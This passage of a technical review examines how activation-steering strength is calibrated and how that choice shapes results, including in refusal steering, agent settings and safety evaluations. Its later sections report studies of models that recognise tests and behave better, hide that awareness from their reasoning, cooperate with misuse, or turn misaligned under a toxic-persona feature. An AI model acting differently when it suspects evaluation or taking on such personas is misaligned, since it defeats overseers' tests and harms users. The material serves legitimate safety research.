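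On Gemma 3 27B, the estimator needed about 15 trials to beat a grid of 39 combinations, which covered every fifth layer at strengths of 1, 2 and 3. However, the estimator could choose any layer and use strengths above 3. For 8 of the 20 concepts, the best setting that Robertson and colleagues found on this model had a strength above 3. Some of the estimator's advantage therefore came from having better options to search. A random search over the same options would show how much came from the search method, but the published comparison includes only the grid.

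The score was the plain average of a concept score and a coherence score, both from 0 to 100. A perfectly coherent answer with no trace of the concept scores 50, but would score zero under the harmonic mean used in AxBench. This makes some of the best settings less impressive than they look, such as those for the evil concept, which scored 59.9 on Llama 3.3 70B and 55.3 on Gemma 2 2B.

It also affects how Robertson and colleagues measured speed, the number of trials a search took to reach 95% of its own best score. For evil on Gemma 2 2B, 95% of the best score is 52.5, only 2.5 points above the score of a coherent answer that ignores the concept. Researchers also can't use this measure to decide when to stop a search, because they don't know the best score until the search ends.

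### Ruling out layers in advance

Most layers are poor places to steer, and two studies found ways to skip them using activations already collected to build the vector. Robertson and colleagues built each vector from 500 pairs of activations, one with the concept and one without. Before searching, they took the difference within each pair at the last prompt token and measured how closely these differences agreed in direction. They then searched only the 15 layers where the differences agreed most. On Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers, this cuts the number of combinations to search from 720 to 135.

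The average number of trials needed to reach 95% of the best score fell from 13.7 to 8.2, a reduction of 39.8%, or about 550 answers per search. The best score barely changed. The number of trials varied widely, with standard deviations of 10.7 and 8.0 respectively.

The 8.2 is probably due more to the filter than to the estimator. Robertson and colleagues used Optuna, software that by default picks its first ten trials at random. If they kept that setting, many of the filtered searches reached 95% before the estimator was used to pick any trials.

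In 8 of 60 combinations of model and concept, the filter noticeably lowered the best score, by up to 10.8 points. The clearest failure was the Golden Gate Bridge concept on Gemma 2 2B, where the filter excluded the two best layers, 24 and 25, and the best score fell by about nine points. Robertson and colleagues found that such failures mostly occurred when agreement at the end of the prompt and agreement during the response peaked at different layers. Adding the layers with the highest agreement during the response halved the number of failures. They tested this fix on the same 60 combinations, so it still needs to be tested on new concepts.

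They also found that searches tended to need more trials for concepts where the direction of the difference changed from question to question. The correlation was 0.44, so this measure accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in search length. It could help a researcher decide which concepts to give a larger budget, but it can't predict how many trials any one concept will need.

*Sweep Less, Steer More* cuts the layers much further. It ranks them by how well the activations with and without the behavior separate along the steering vector:

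separation = (difference between the two averages) ÷ (typical standard deviation within a group)

The full sweep tested five strengths at each of 22 layers, or 110 runs, for each of five behaviors on three models. Testing only the top-ranked layer takes five runs, and testing the top three takes 15. The table shows the median share of the full sweep's improvement that each shortcut recovered.

| Task and source of the vector | Top layer, 5 runs | Top three layers, 15 runs |
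|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, answer letter | 83% | 97% |
| Free text, average over the response | 89% | 100% |
| Free text, last token of the prompt | 80% | 99% |
| Free text, last token of the response | 33% | 90% |

Using only the top three layers can fail badly even when the median result is good. With the vector from the last prompt token, steering Llama 3.1 8B toward hallucination raised the score from 0.28 to 0.97 in the full sweep, but only to 0.60 with the top three layers. The test sets were small, with 50 questions for multiple choice and 32 for free text. In multiple choice, the median gap between the top three layers and the best layer was 0.02, equivalent to one question out of 50.

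The number of runs falls only because fewer layers are tested, since each remaining layer still gets all five strengths. Searching over strengths could reduce the number further. In the free-text experiments, a strength counted as valid only if at least 29 of 32 responses were fluent. If fluency only falls as strength rises, bisection finds the highest valid strength out of five in at most three tests, so three layers would need at most 9 runs instead of 15. The highest valid strength is not always the best one, so the researcher might still want to test the one below it.

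### Searching five weights at once

Grid search becomes impractical when several vectors each need a strength. Five vectors with five possible strengths each give 3,125 combinations. *Steer2Adapt* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used Bayesian optimization to choose five strengths together. For reasoning tasks, the vectors represented the Big Five personality traits, such as openness and conscientiousness. For safety tasks, they represented fairness, sycophancy, refusal, hallucination and lawfulness.

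Each search used only 12 task examples, a balanced mix of ones the unsteered model got right and ones it got wrong. The objective rewards a higher probability of the correct answer on the examples the model got wrong. It subtracts a large penalty when steering turns a right answer into a wrong one, and a smaller penalty when steering only lowers the model's confidence in a right answer. Han and colleagues added the penalties because maximizing accuracy on so few examples could easily overfit.

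Using probabilities also removes the noise that comes from sampling answers. A sampled answer is either right or wrong, so it takes many samples to tell whether a small change in strength helped. The probability of the correct answer can show this in one pass through the model. This only works when the researcher knows the correct answer in advance, which is usually not the case when steering toward a style or persona. Using probabilities also doesn't reduce the error from the choice of examples, since twelve examples may not represent the task, however precisely the search measures performance on them.

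Across nine tasks and three models, performance improved by an average of 8.2% over the unsteered model. Han and colleagues tested a simpler method that tried each of the five vectors alone at four strengths and kept the best of the 20 settings. The combined vectors had a higher average score in 24 of 27 task-model combinations. The simpler method differed both in how it searched and in being unable to mix vectors. The comparison shows that mixing vectors helps, but not that Bayesian optimization finds better mixtures than random trials would.

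The objective did not measure general language ability, so the search could not account for damage to it. Steering slightly reduced this ability. Accuracy on five grammar tests fell by an average of 2.37%, and by about 4.5% for the refusal and sycophancy vectors.

### Judging an answer by its first few tokens

A researcher can shorten each test instead of testing fewer settings. Fan and colleagues trained a classifier, SteerBoost, to predict from the first six tokens whether an answer will be under-steered, successful or over-steered. The language model generates those tokens with steering, then processes the same tokens without it, so any difference in activations comes from the steering vector. The classifier, a large set of small decision trees, uses measurements such as how closely that difference lines up with the vector at various layers. The first two tokens supplied more than three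 quarters of the useful information.

The classifier detected 87% to 93% of over-steered outputs but mislabeled 20% to 37% of successful ones as under-steered. For difference-of-means vectors, its overall score (macro-F1, where 1 is perfect) was about 0.8 for concepts in its training data and 0.72 for 30 new ones.

To find a strength for each prompt, Fan and colleagues generated the first few tokens at all 45 strengths and ranked the strengths by their predicted chance of success. They then generated full answers in that order until one succeeded or they had tried 20. The search found a success for about 98% as many prompts as the full grid did, while generating 11% as many tokens. It used about 40% as many tokens as trying strengths in ascending order until one succeeded.

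If a full answer has 200 tokens, the full grid generates 9,000 tokens per prompt, and 11% of that is 990. The 45 short beginnings use 270 of those tokens, leaving 720, enough for about 3.6 full answers. So the classifier usually ranks a working strength near the top of its list.

These figures don't include the work of generating and labeling ASTEER, the dataset that trained the classifier. That work is worthwhile for someone who will steer the same model toward many concepts, but not for someone with a single vector. With Qwen3 1.7B, Fan and colleagues also trained a classifier on one kind of vector and tested it on the other. It kept some of its accuracy, so a new kind of vector may not require an entirely new dataset.

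The goal here is to find one good answer for each prompt, which is easier than finding a strength that works reliably. If each of 45 strengths independently has a 10% chance of success on a prompt, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 99%. The researcher can use the successful answer, but the strength that produced it would fail nine times out of ten if used again on that prompt.

### Why the best strength looks better than it is

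The same kind of luck affects any search that picks the highest measured score. Suppose nine strengths all have a true success rate of 50%, and a researcher measures each on 50 outputs. Each measured rate has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and the highest of the nine is on average about 1.5 standard errors above the truth. The chosen strength will therefore appear to succeed about 60% of the time, although it is no better than the others.

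The table shows how many percentage points too high the best measured rate is, on average, when all strengths are equally good.

| Strengths tested | 50 outputs each | 200 outputs each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 8 | 4 |
| 9 | 10 | 5 |
| 20 | 13 | 7 |
| 50 | 16 | 8 |

The bias is smaller when few strengths are close to the best. In the invented example from the first section, with 50 outputs at each of the six strengths, the winner is nearly always 0.3 or 0.4, and its measured rate is only about 3.5 points too high.

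This bias can determine which method scores higher in a comparison. If a researcher tries nine strengths of a steering vector but only one prompt, and reports the best result for each, the bias raises steering's score by up to 10 points relative to prompting. The advantage is larger for a method with more settings to tune.

Robertson and colleagues took their final scores from the same 100 questions that guided their searches. If scores vary between questions with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error for each setting is 2 points. The best of ten equally good settings would then score about 3 points too high. The true bias is probably smaller, because the model answered the same questions at every setting, so an easy set of questions would raise all the scores.

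Limits on incoherence have a similar problem. *Sweep Less, Steer More* requires at least 29 of 32 responses to be fluent, which is close to a 10% limit on broken responses. A strength at which 20% of responses are broken still passes 9% of the time. If a search tests several such strengths, one of them may well pass, and strong steering often scores highest on the behavior.

Measuring the chosen strength again on new prompts corrects the reported success rate, though it doesn't improve the choice of strength. *Sweep Less, Steer More* chooses the layer and strength on one set of examples and reports the result on another. In the example with nine equal strengths, 50 new outputs would average a 50% success rate, which is the true rate, and would add only 11% to the 450 outputs already generated.

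### Comparisons that are still missing

No published study appears to have compared these searches with staircases, stochastic approximation or clinical designs on the same steering vectors. The reported savings can't substitute for that comparison because each has a different baseline. The 39.8% is relative to the same search without a filter, the 11% is relative to a full grid for every prompt, and the cut from 110 runs to 15 is relative to a sweep over layers.

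The studies also report scores and resource use, but apparently not how much the chosen strength varies between runs of the same search. This variation matters most when the target is a threshold. In the invented example, an error of 0.1 in relative strength raises the incoherence rate from 10% to 30%.

Much of the missing comparison could be simulated without generating new text. At each step, a search would pick a strength and a prompt, then look up the label in ASTEER. Researchers could run a staircase, a Parzen estimator and continual reassessment thousands of times each on the same concepts and compare every result with the full curve. The simulations would cover only ASTEER's prompts and small models. They also could not show what happens when a search tries the same prompt twice at the same strength, because ASTEER stores only one output per combination.

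## Whether a calibrated strength carries over to other prompts and settings

Researchers usually calibrate steering on single chat replies, but the model may later use tools, hold longer conversations or follow a different prompt format. The calibrated strength is still right in those settings only if the dose curve is roughly the same.

The evidence on transfer is mixed. *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (2026) tested a vector on six tools that were absent from the data used to build it. With the coefficient fixed at −2, the vector made calls to all six much less likely. Liu and Sreedhar report in *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM* that their vector controlled cognitive biases in an instruction-tuned model but did not transfer cleanly to a reasoning model with the same architecture. The dose also depends on which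 tokens are steered. Gao and colleagues used strengths up to 3 when they steered every token, but up to 50 on Gemma and 80 on Llama when they steered only the output tokens.

None of these results shows how far the dose curve moved, which would require measuring the curve in both settings. A coefficient can keep working in a new setting even if the best coefficient has changed, and a vector that seems to fail there may only need a different dose.

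### The same vector in a chat and in an agent

Pinto (2026), in *Present but Rescaled*, compared refusal steering in two settings. Each model received the same request either as plain chat or in an agent format called ReAct, in which it writes out its reasoning, calls a tool and reads the result. The study summarized each comparison with a ratio:

transfer ratio = (effect of steering in the agent) ÷ (effect of steering in chat)

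For vectors that suppress refusal, the ratio ranged from 0.43 on Yi 1.5 9B to 2.00 on Gemma 2 9B. In the three models where Pinto checked, the added direction reached the later layers in both settings, and those layers carried 83% to 116% as much of it in the agent as in chat.

In a follow-up, Pinto argues that this ratio doesn't show whether the curve moved sideways or changed height, which is what a researcher most needs to know. Pinto therefore compares half-effect strengths, the values of α at which the response is halfway between the bottom and the top of the fitted dose curve.

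In an invented example, a vector raises the refusal rate in chat by up to 60 percentage points, with a half-effect strength of 10. At α = 10, the effect is 30 points in chat and 44 in the agent, a ratio of about 1.5. Two very different agent curves give that result. One is the chat curve shifted left to a half-effect strength of 8, and the other keeps the half-effect strength of 10 but levels off at 88 points instead of 60.

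| α | Chat effect | Agent, curve moved left | Ratio | Agent, taller curve | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7 | 16 | 2.3 | 10 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 16 | 30 | 1.9 | 24 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 30 | 44 | 1.5 | 44 | 1.5 |
| 14 | 53 | 57 | 1.1 | 78 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 59 | 60 | 1.0 | 86 | 1.5 |

If the curve moved left, subtracting 2 from any chat strength restores the chat effect. If it grew taller, the amount to subtract depends on the strength, and is about 1.3 at α = 10 and 3.2 at α = 14. The researcher can't determine which correction to use from a measurement at α = 10 alone.

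Pinto's own data show how misleading it can be to test only one strength. With a vector that induces refusal, Qwen2.5-7B has a half-effect strength of 33.0 in chat and 20.6 in the agent. The first study tested α = 24, which lies between the two, and found an effect at least 3.68 times as large in the agent as in chat. For Llama-3.1-8B, the half-effect strength is 4.84 in chat and 5.85 in the agent. The first study tested α = 4, which is below both, and found an effect only 0.057 times as large in the agent. From chat to agent, the half-effect strength fell by 38% for Qwen and rose by 21% for Llama, but the ratios make these shifts look like a huge gain in control and an almost total loss of it.

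### Eight pairs of curves

The follow-up fitted eight pairs of dose curves on six models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, using about 200 requests at each strength. For vectors that induce refusal, a response counted only if it was both a refusal and coherent. At every strength, Pinto also steered with at least five random directions of the same size. Two pairs failed a validity check based on those controls. The other six gave these shifts from chat to agent:

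| Model | Vector's effect | Change in half-effect strength | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | More refusal | +1.0 | +0.8 to +1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | More refusal | −0.2 | −1.3 to +0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | More refusal | −12.4 | −13.7 to −10.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Less refusal | −10.9 | −15.8 to −4.6 |
| OLMo-2-7B | Less refusal | −5.5 | −7.9 to −3.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | More refusal | −886 | −945 to −806 |

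Only the sign of the difference can be compared between models, because each model has its own scale of activations. A model usually needs less steering as an agent than in chat, but Llama needs more. Llama's result depends on the highest strengths, and when Pinto leaves them out, the interval runs from −0.03 to +1.59 and no longer excludes zero.

In every case that Pinto could score, the transfer ratio was above 1 at some strengths and below 1 at others, so the same vector on the same model would count as amplified or weakened depending on the α tested. Near the top of both curves, a small difference in height is enough to make the ratio cross 1. A sideways shift alone cannot make it cross, since the ratio in the invented example only falls toward 1. Pinto also found that the agent curves were not just shifted copies of the chat curves.

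The comparison is confounded because the chat prompt included an instruction that encouraged compliance and the agent prompt did not. Part of the shifts may therefore be due to prompt differences unrelated to tools. One independent researcher directed the study, which used fairly small models, and an autonomous AI research system ran the experiments. The finding that the curves shift is better supported than any particular number in the table.

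### A false shift and a failed forecast

One of the two excluded pairs, OLMo-2-7B with a vector that induces refusal, had appeared to show the largest upward shift. Its fitted half-effect strength rose by 20.4, but reading the crossing point directly from the data gave a fall of 3.6.

The cause was a collapse in coherence. At α = 43, none of the 200 chat outputs was coherent, so the analysis dropped that strength from the chat curve. Two of the agent outputs were coherent, so the analysis kept that strength in the agent curve. The code could not compute an uncertainty from two outputs and assigned the smallest value allowed, which gave the least reliable measurement the most weight. At strengths past the collapse, the response was falling, and the fitted curve fell with it.

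Any search that fits a curve can make this mistake. It helps to require a minimum number of coherent outputs at each strength, to fit both settings over the same range, and to check that the fitted midpoint lies between two tested strengths, one with a measured rate below the midpoint rate and one with a rate above it.

Pinto also tried to predict the shifts without generating text, using how sensitive each model's next-token predictions were to the vector. A measure based on this sensitivity ranked the shifts perfectly on the first four models, and again on five. Before running Gemma-3-12B, Pinto registered a prediction that its shift would be upward and the largest of all relative to activation size. The fitted formula forecast a rise of 56 units, but the shift was 886 units downward. A perfect ranking of four or five models is weak evidence, and at present nobody has a tested way to convert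 a chat strength into an agent strength.

### Relative strength does not remove the shift

Xenos and colleagues write that relative strength has "the same meaning at every layer and in every model". Pinto's data partly support this for comparisons between models. Raw half-effect strengths in chat differed by a factor of 479 across the six valid cases. Dividing by activation length reduced this factor to 22, or to 2.7 when Gemma-3-12B was excluded.

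The same correction fails between the chat and agent settings. In the five cases without Gemma-3-12B, activations were 9% to 14% shorter in the agent setting than in chat, so the same α was a larger dose relative to the activations. That would lower the half-effect strength in every model, but Llama's rose. For Qwen2.5-7B, it would lower the half-effect strength from 33.0 to no lower than about 28, but the measured value was 20.6.

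The remaining option is to search again in the setting where the model will work. Pinto first ran a small pilot in chat to locate the steep part of the curve, then tested at least five strengths covering at least a fourfold range in both settings. Most grids are too narrow to meet that standard, and only one of the 25 cases in the earlier study's data with a grid in both settings did. Once the top and bottom of the agent's curve are known, its half-effect strength is a threshold target, so a staircase or a bisection could find it with fewer episodes. The chat value is a reasonable place to start if the search can move far from it in either direction. The incoherence limit needs to be measured separately, because the half-effect strength does not show where text breaks down.

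### The case against any single strength

Some researchers instead conclude that if the right strength depends on the context, the strength should not be fixed across contexts. Under the theory, the right strength varies because the α at which a word's probability peaks depends on the model's probabilities for that prompt before steering.

*Noise Out, Bias In* (2026) gives a formal argument that one constant strength may not suit every example in diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over repeated steps instead of writing it in order. Each example has a minimum strength that brings the behavior to the desired level. If the highest of these minimums exceeds the largest strength that keeps every output coherent, no constant strength works for all the examples. For instance, if one prompt steers well only between 0.2 and 0.3 and another only between 0.4 and 0.6, any single strength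 fails on at least one of them.

The proof is sound, but how much it matters depends on the prompts. Varying the strength from prompt to prompt helps only when prompts that need more steering can also tolerate more. If the second prompt's output in the example broke down at 0.3, even a constant strength chosen for that prompt alone would fail.

The most direct remedy is to search for a suitable strength for every input. *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* (2026) uses this approach. Its search rejects outputs that repeat themselves or reach the length limit without ending, then favors stronger steering but penalizes outputs that drift too far from the model's usual predictions. The drawback is that each answer requires generating several candidates.

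### A gate on each token

Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, avoid the repeated generation by letting a classifier set the strength. To reduce toxicity, they collect activations from 32 toxic sentences and 32 ordinary ones. At each layer they train a logistic classifier to tell the two groups apart. While the model writes, the classifier estimates the probability *g* that the current token's activation comes from toxic text, and the update becomes

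*h* ← *h* + *g*α*v*

With α = 2, a token with *g* = 0.9 gets a strength of 1.8 and a token with *g* = 0.05 gets 0.1. The table shows the share of toxic output for a vector built from contrasting averages. For each method, the team chose the α that reduced toxicity most while keeping perplexity within 5%, and accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, within 3%, of their original values.

| Model | No steering | Same strength for every token | Gated strength |
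|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 25.5% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 18.5% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29.4% | 14.2% | 9.8% |

The gate helps because most text needs no correction. In a demonstration, the team steered a model away from the topic of bananas. Without the gate, steering at α = 1 turned the opening of a fairy tale about an old man in a forest into a passage about programming, but with the gate the model continued the tale even at α = 2.

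### A strength learned from examples

Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, learn the strength itself. At each layer they compute

α = *c* · *h* + *b*

where *c* is a list of numbers as long as the activation, *b* is a constant, and the dot product measures how far the activation points along *c*. Setting *c* to zero gives an ordinary fixed strength for that layer. The steering vector stays as it was, and training adjusts only *c* and *b* to make ten example answers more likely. The strength can differ at every token and can even change sign.

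Hsu and colleagues asked for a structured output with two rewrites of a text, one to be steered toward negative sentiment and one toward positive, plus an exact copy. The learned strength steered the two rewrites in opposite directions and left the copy almost untouched. A fixed α cannot do this because it pushes everything the same way.

They also tested 11 tasks in which the model had to show a behavior not mentioned in the prompt. The table gives average accuracy and includes runs that used a random direction instead of the steering vector.

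| Type of strength | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed strength | 51.3 | 65.1 | 73.8 | 74.4 |
| Gated strength | 49.0 | 67.7 | 75.4 | 76.6 |
| Learned strength | 58.9 | 86.5 | 83.6 | 88.0 |
| Fixed strength, random direction | 22.9 | 32.0 | 24.7 | 35.6 |
| Learned strength, random direction | 46.5 | 72.4 | 63.1 | 65.6 |

The gate of Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues had little effect here. Hsu and colleagues point out that it detects when to steer but does not learn how strongly. The tasks may also have limited its effect, since every test prompt called for steering.

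The learned strength beat the fixed strength by 34 points on step-by-step arithmetic but by only 1.5 on positive sentiment, and it trailed by almost five points on ornate vocabulary. Most steering studies calibrate strength for behaviors like sentiment and vocabulary, where the case against a fixed strength is weakest.

On Qwen2.5-7B, a learned strength applied to a random direction beat a fixed strength applied to the real vector. Much of the information about the task must therefore be in *c*, so the method is closer to light fine-tuning than to choosing a better dose.

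Learned strengths do not always carry over to other tasks either. When the team steered Llama-3.1-70B toward refusing toxic requests, its score on a test based on MMLU questions fell by 88 points with the learned strength and by 6 with the fixed one. When they steered it toward step-by-step arithmetic, the score fell by 6 points with the learned strength and by 46 with the fixed one. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) also found uneven results. In its tests of unbiased behavior, the learned strength averaged 66.4 across nine settings and the fixed strength averaged 30.8, but the learned strength scored zero in one setting.

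Steering at fewer tokens can also limit damage. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) steered only a short span starting at the last token of the prompt. Across four models and five tasks, this often kept much of the behavioral effect and preserved more of the model's general ability than steering throughout, and it was competitive with policies that vary the strength. The method still requires choosing a strength, and the choice depends on the length of the span, because strong steering at one token can approximate weaker steering over several.

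### What is left to calibrate

Most input-dependent methods still leave one number to calibrate, which trades effect against damage. The gate multiplies a global α, which Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues varied from 0 to 10, and they note that results depend on it. Adding a gate also changes the best α, since a model steered at fewer tokens can tolerate stronger steering at each one. *Neural Procedural Memory* adjusts its strength to keep the model's predictions close to their unsteered values, but someone has to decide how close. The searches used to find a fixed strength apply unchanged to the number that remains in each method.

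Learned strengths are a partial exception because training sets their size, so there is no global scale to search. On Qwen2.5-7B, Hsu and colleagues needed 168 seconds of tuning, compared with 3,623 seconds for a grid search over fixed strengths. An adaptive search would narrow that gap. Learning the strengths also requires example answers that show the behavior, which a researcher studying an unusual or harmful behavior may not have.

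A fixed dose also makes evaluation results easier to interpret. If the strength depends on the input, a difference in behavior between two prompts may come from how the model treats them or from how much steering each received. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark that stress-tests steering methods, therefore sets one layer and one reference coefficient for each model and method before testing. Another team can repeat the experiment from those numbers. An experiment with a published gate could be repeated too, but readers would need the gate's output on every token to know what dose each prompt received.

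In Pinto's results, Llama's half-effect strength is α = 4.84 in chat and 5.85 as an agent. An evaluation that compares the two settings could use 4.84 in both, or match the half-effect strengths by using 4.84 in chat and 5.85 in the agent. Using the same α shows what happens when a developer moves a steered model into a new setting without recalibrating it. Matching the half-effect strengths is better for testing whether the agent differs from the chat model in other ways when steering affects both equally.

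## How the choice of strength changes safety evaluations

Reporting the steering strength lets others repeat a safety experiment, but the result still depends on the strength chosen. Steering that is too weak can make a dangerous model look safe. Steering that is too strong can also do this, because incoherent output contains little harmful content that anyone could use, or it can make a safe model look dangerous by damaging its ability to refuse.

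### Suppressing a model's awareness of being tested

A model that recognizes a safety test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Researchers therefore look for the activation direction that separates test prompts from ordinary ones and subtract it during the test.

The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report Anthropic published with the model in February 2026, describes such an experiment. Anthropic built four vectors from contrasting prompts. One, called Testing vs. Conversation, came from a single pair of prompts, one describing the assistant as undergoing testing through a simulated conversation and the other describing it as just having a conversation. Two others averaged a larger set of prompts about evaluation, and the last contrasted fictional scenarios with real ones. The controls were vectors from pairs unrelated to safety, such as a train arriving at a station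 and a train leaving it.

The team steered at all layers with a strength of 0.1, where 1 is the average activation length in the middle layer. They describe 0.1 as roughly the highest strength that kept degenerate or otherwise unusual outputs negligible. This is a threshold target, though the card gives no numerical limit. Steering at all layers also gives a larger dose than steering at one layer with the same strength, because each layer passes its activation on to the next. If ten layers each add 0.1 in the same direction and nothing counteracts it, the total is 1.

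In automated audits, where another model plays out risky scenarios with Opus 4.6, subtracting the Testing vs. Conversation vector moderately increased misaligned behavior. The increase came mostly from cooperation with human misuse and harmful system prompts. Steered this way, Opus 4.6 misbehaved more than unsteered Opus 4.5 but less than unsteered Sonnet 4.5. The other three vectors and the controls had much smaller effects. In separate tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime, misbehavior stayed near zero with every vector.

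Those near-zero results are less reassuring than they look, because steering at that strength did not remove the model's awareness of being tested. Anthropic checked this in the blackmail test with an activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's activations in words. Steering almost eliminated the model's statements about being tested, but the oracle still found signs of awareness in a fairly high share of the transcripts.

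A partial dose of steering can leave much of a model's misbehavior undetected. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of conversations when it suspects a test and in 20% when it does not.

| Share of conversations with awareness | Misbehavior |
|---|---|
| 80% (no steering) | 5.6% |
| 50% (strongest coherent dose) | 11% |
| 0% (full removal) | 20% |

The experiment finds that misbehavior rises by 5.4 percentage points, while fully removing awareness would raise it by 14.4. A researcher who measured awareness as well as misbehavior could correct for this. Misbehavior rose by 5.4 points when awareness fell by 30, or 0.18 points per point of awareness. Removing the other 50 points of awareness would add 9 more, bringing the misbehavior rate to 20%. This correction works only if the awareness measure is accurate and steering affects misbehavior solely by reducing awareness. Anthropic questions the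 second assumption because suspicion of a test may be part of how the model recognizes misuse, in which case that suspicion would also affect its behavior in real use.

In its section on model internals, Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an investigator model that reads transcripts together with activations translated into text, and looks for places where the two disagree. The investigator found cases where the model under evaluation internally represented a conversation as a test, never mentioned this, and behaved well. Because this method reads activations rather than steering them, it requires no choice of strength, but it cannot show how the model would have behaved without that representation.

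### A limit that moves with the sample

In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) built a model in which awareness is easier to measure. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognizes an evaluation and not to mention evaluations in its reasoning. They then steered it toward believing it was in ordinary use and counted how often the sign still appeared.

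The researchers tested each vector on 11 groups of six layers, at strengths of 4%, 8% and 12% of each layer's typical activation length. They kept the setting that changed the marker rate most while keeping accuracy within five points of normal on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions. With 200 questions, the selected setting for the best vector was 8% at layers 20 to 40, which reduced the marker rate from 98.2% to 76.0%.

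They then tested more strengths at the same layers on 500 questions:

| Strength per layer | Answers with the marker | Change in accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1% | – |
| 8% | 82.8% | +0.8 |
| 10% | 69.0% | −1.2 |
| 12% | 46.6% | −0.2 |
| 13% | 40.0% | −4.0 |
| 14% | 29.6% | −7.4 |

A strength of 12% reduced the marker rate by 51 points and barely lowered accuracy. It had been an option in the first round, so it was presumably rejected then for missing the accuracy limit. That could easily happen by chance. If steering flips one answer in five between right and wrong, the measured change in accuracy on 200 questions has a standard error of about three points. For a setting that truly lowers accuracy by 2.5 points, the measured drop would then exceed a five-point limit about one time in five. Here, going from 8% to 12% more than tripled the measured effect on awareness.

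The first round also overestimated the effect of the selected setting. At 8%, the marker rate fell by 22 points on 200 questions but by only 15 on 500. Selection bias probably explains some of that gap, since the setting was chosen partly because its measured effect was large.

For their main results, Donnelly and colleagues used the 12% setting on benchmarks not used for tuning. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the marker rate fell from 99.9% to 79.1%. On MMLU, it fell only from 99.7% to 90.6%. A sentence in the system prompt telling the model that it was not being evaluated brought both rates below 1%. So the strongest acceptable dose on one set of questions left evaluation awareness nearly intact on another, where a safety test using that dose would have tested a model that still recognized the evaluation. This failure is visible because the model has a marker, which most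 models lack.

### Steering toward misaligned behavior

Other safety studies steer models toward harmful behavior to find which internal directions produce it. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) investigated why a model fine-tuned on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code or incorrect car advice, can start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. They compared GPT-4o's sparse-autoencoder features before and after this fine-tuning and picked 1,000 of the 2.1 million features, mainly by how much their activity had increased.

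They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 features at one fixed strength. They then adjusted the strength for each feature so that at most 10% of outputs were incoherent, and kept the ten features that controlled misalignment most strongly. Adding the most effective feature, which they call a toxic persona, made the original model misaligned. Subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

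The 10% rule picks the strongest dose that meets the coherence limit, regardless of the misalignment score, so chance variation in that score cannot affect the choice of strength. The rule also limits the effect of resampling incoherent answers until the model gives a coherent one, as the study did. This resampling makes the reported score a share of coherent answers. If at most 10% of answers are incoherent, this share is at most 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.11, times the share of all answers.

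Chance is more likely to have affected which features were selected. Wang and colleagues used the same 44 prompts to find the features and to measure misalignment, and the highest of 1,000 noisy scores is likely to be too high. The suppression results in separately fine-tuned models are a useful check, because chance is unlikely to produce opposite effects in the original model and in several others. The first screen used a fixed dose, so it could also have missed features that need a stronger one.

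They applied a similar limit to training time, which can be treated as a dose like steering strength. In their reinforcement-learning experiments, later versions of a model were more misaligned but also less coherent, so they reported the latest version with under 5% incoherence.

### Low rates at both ends of the curve

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* steered Qwen3.5-27B without such a limit, using a vector derived from insecure-code training, and tested it on 313 harmful requests. An answer counted as misaligned only if it was both harmful and coherent. The paper gives coherence counts for three of the five strengths.

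| α | Coherent answers | Harmful and coherent | Share of all 313 | Share of coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 313 | 1 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 2 | – | 27 | 8.6% | – |
| 2.5 | – | 117 | 37.4% | 37.4% or more |
| 3 | 63 | 40 | 12.8% | 63.5% |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The rates of harmful answers at α = 1 and α = 5 are almost equal, but for different reasons. At α = 1, the model wrote coherent answers and almost none were harmful. At α = 5, only four answers were coherent. None of the four were harmful, but that is statistically compatible with a true rate as high as 60% among coherent answers, so we can't judge the model's safety from the result at α = 5.

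Between steering strengths of 2.5 and 3, misaligned answers fell by two thirds as a share of all answers. As a share of coherent answers, they rose if more than 184 answers were coherent at 2.5, and fell otherwise. If they rose, misalignment would seem to have passed its peak by the first measure but to be still getting worse by the second. The paper calculates the share out of all 313 prompts and warns that the drop is not a return to safe behavior.

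The strength also affects the paper's main comparison, in which steering caused more misalignment than the fine-tuning that produced the vector. On these requests, Qwen3.5-27B gave harmful, coherent answers 23.3% of the time when steered and 19.8% when fine-tuned. In the strength sweep, which steered at different layers, the rate was below 19.8% at α = 2, above it at 2.5 and below it again at 3. A change of 0.5 in α can therefore determine whether steering or fine-tuning looks worse.

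The main comparison used α = 3 for all six models, at layers chosen for each model. The rates for the steered Qwen3.5 models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters were 18.2%, 19.8% and 23.3%. This small increase may not be an effect of size, because α = 3 may not be the same dose in each model, and changing α by half a unit changed the rate by 25 percentage points in the sweep. Plotting the rate against α for each model would show whether size matters.

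### Side effects of vectors with another purpose

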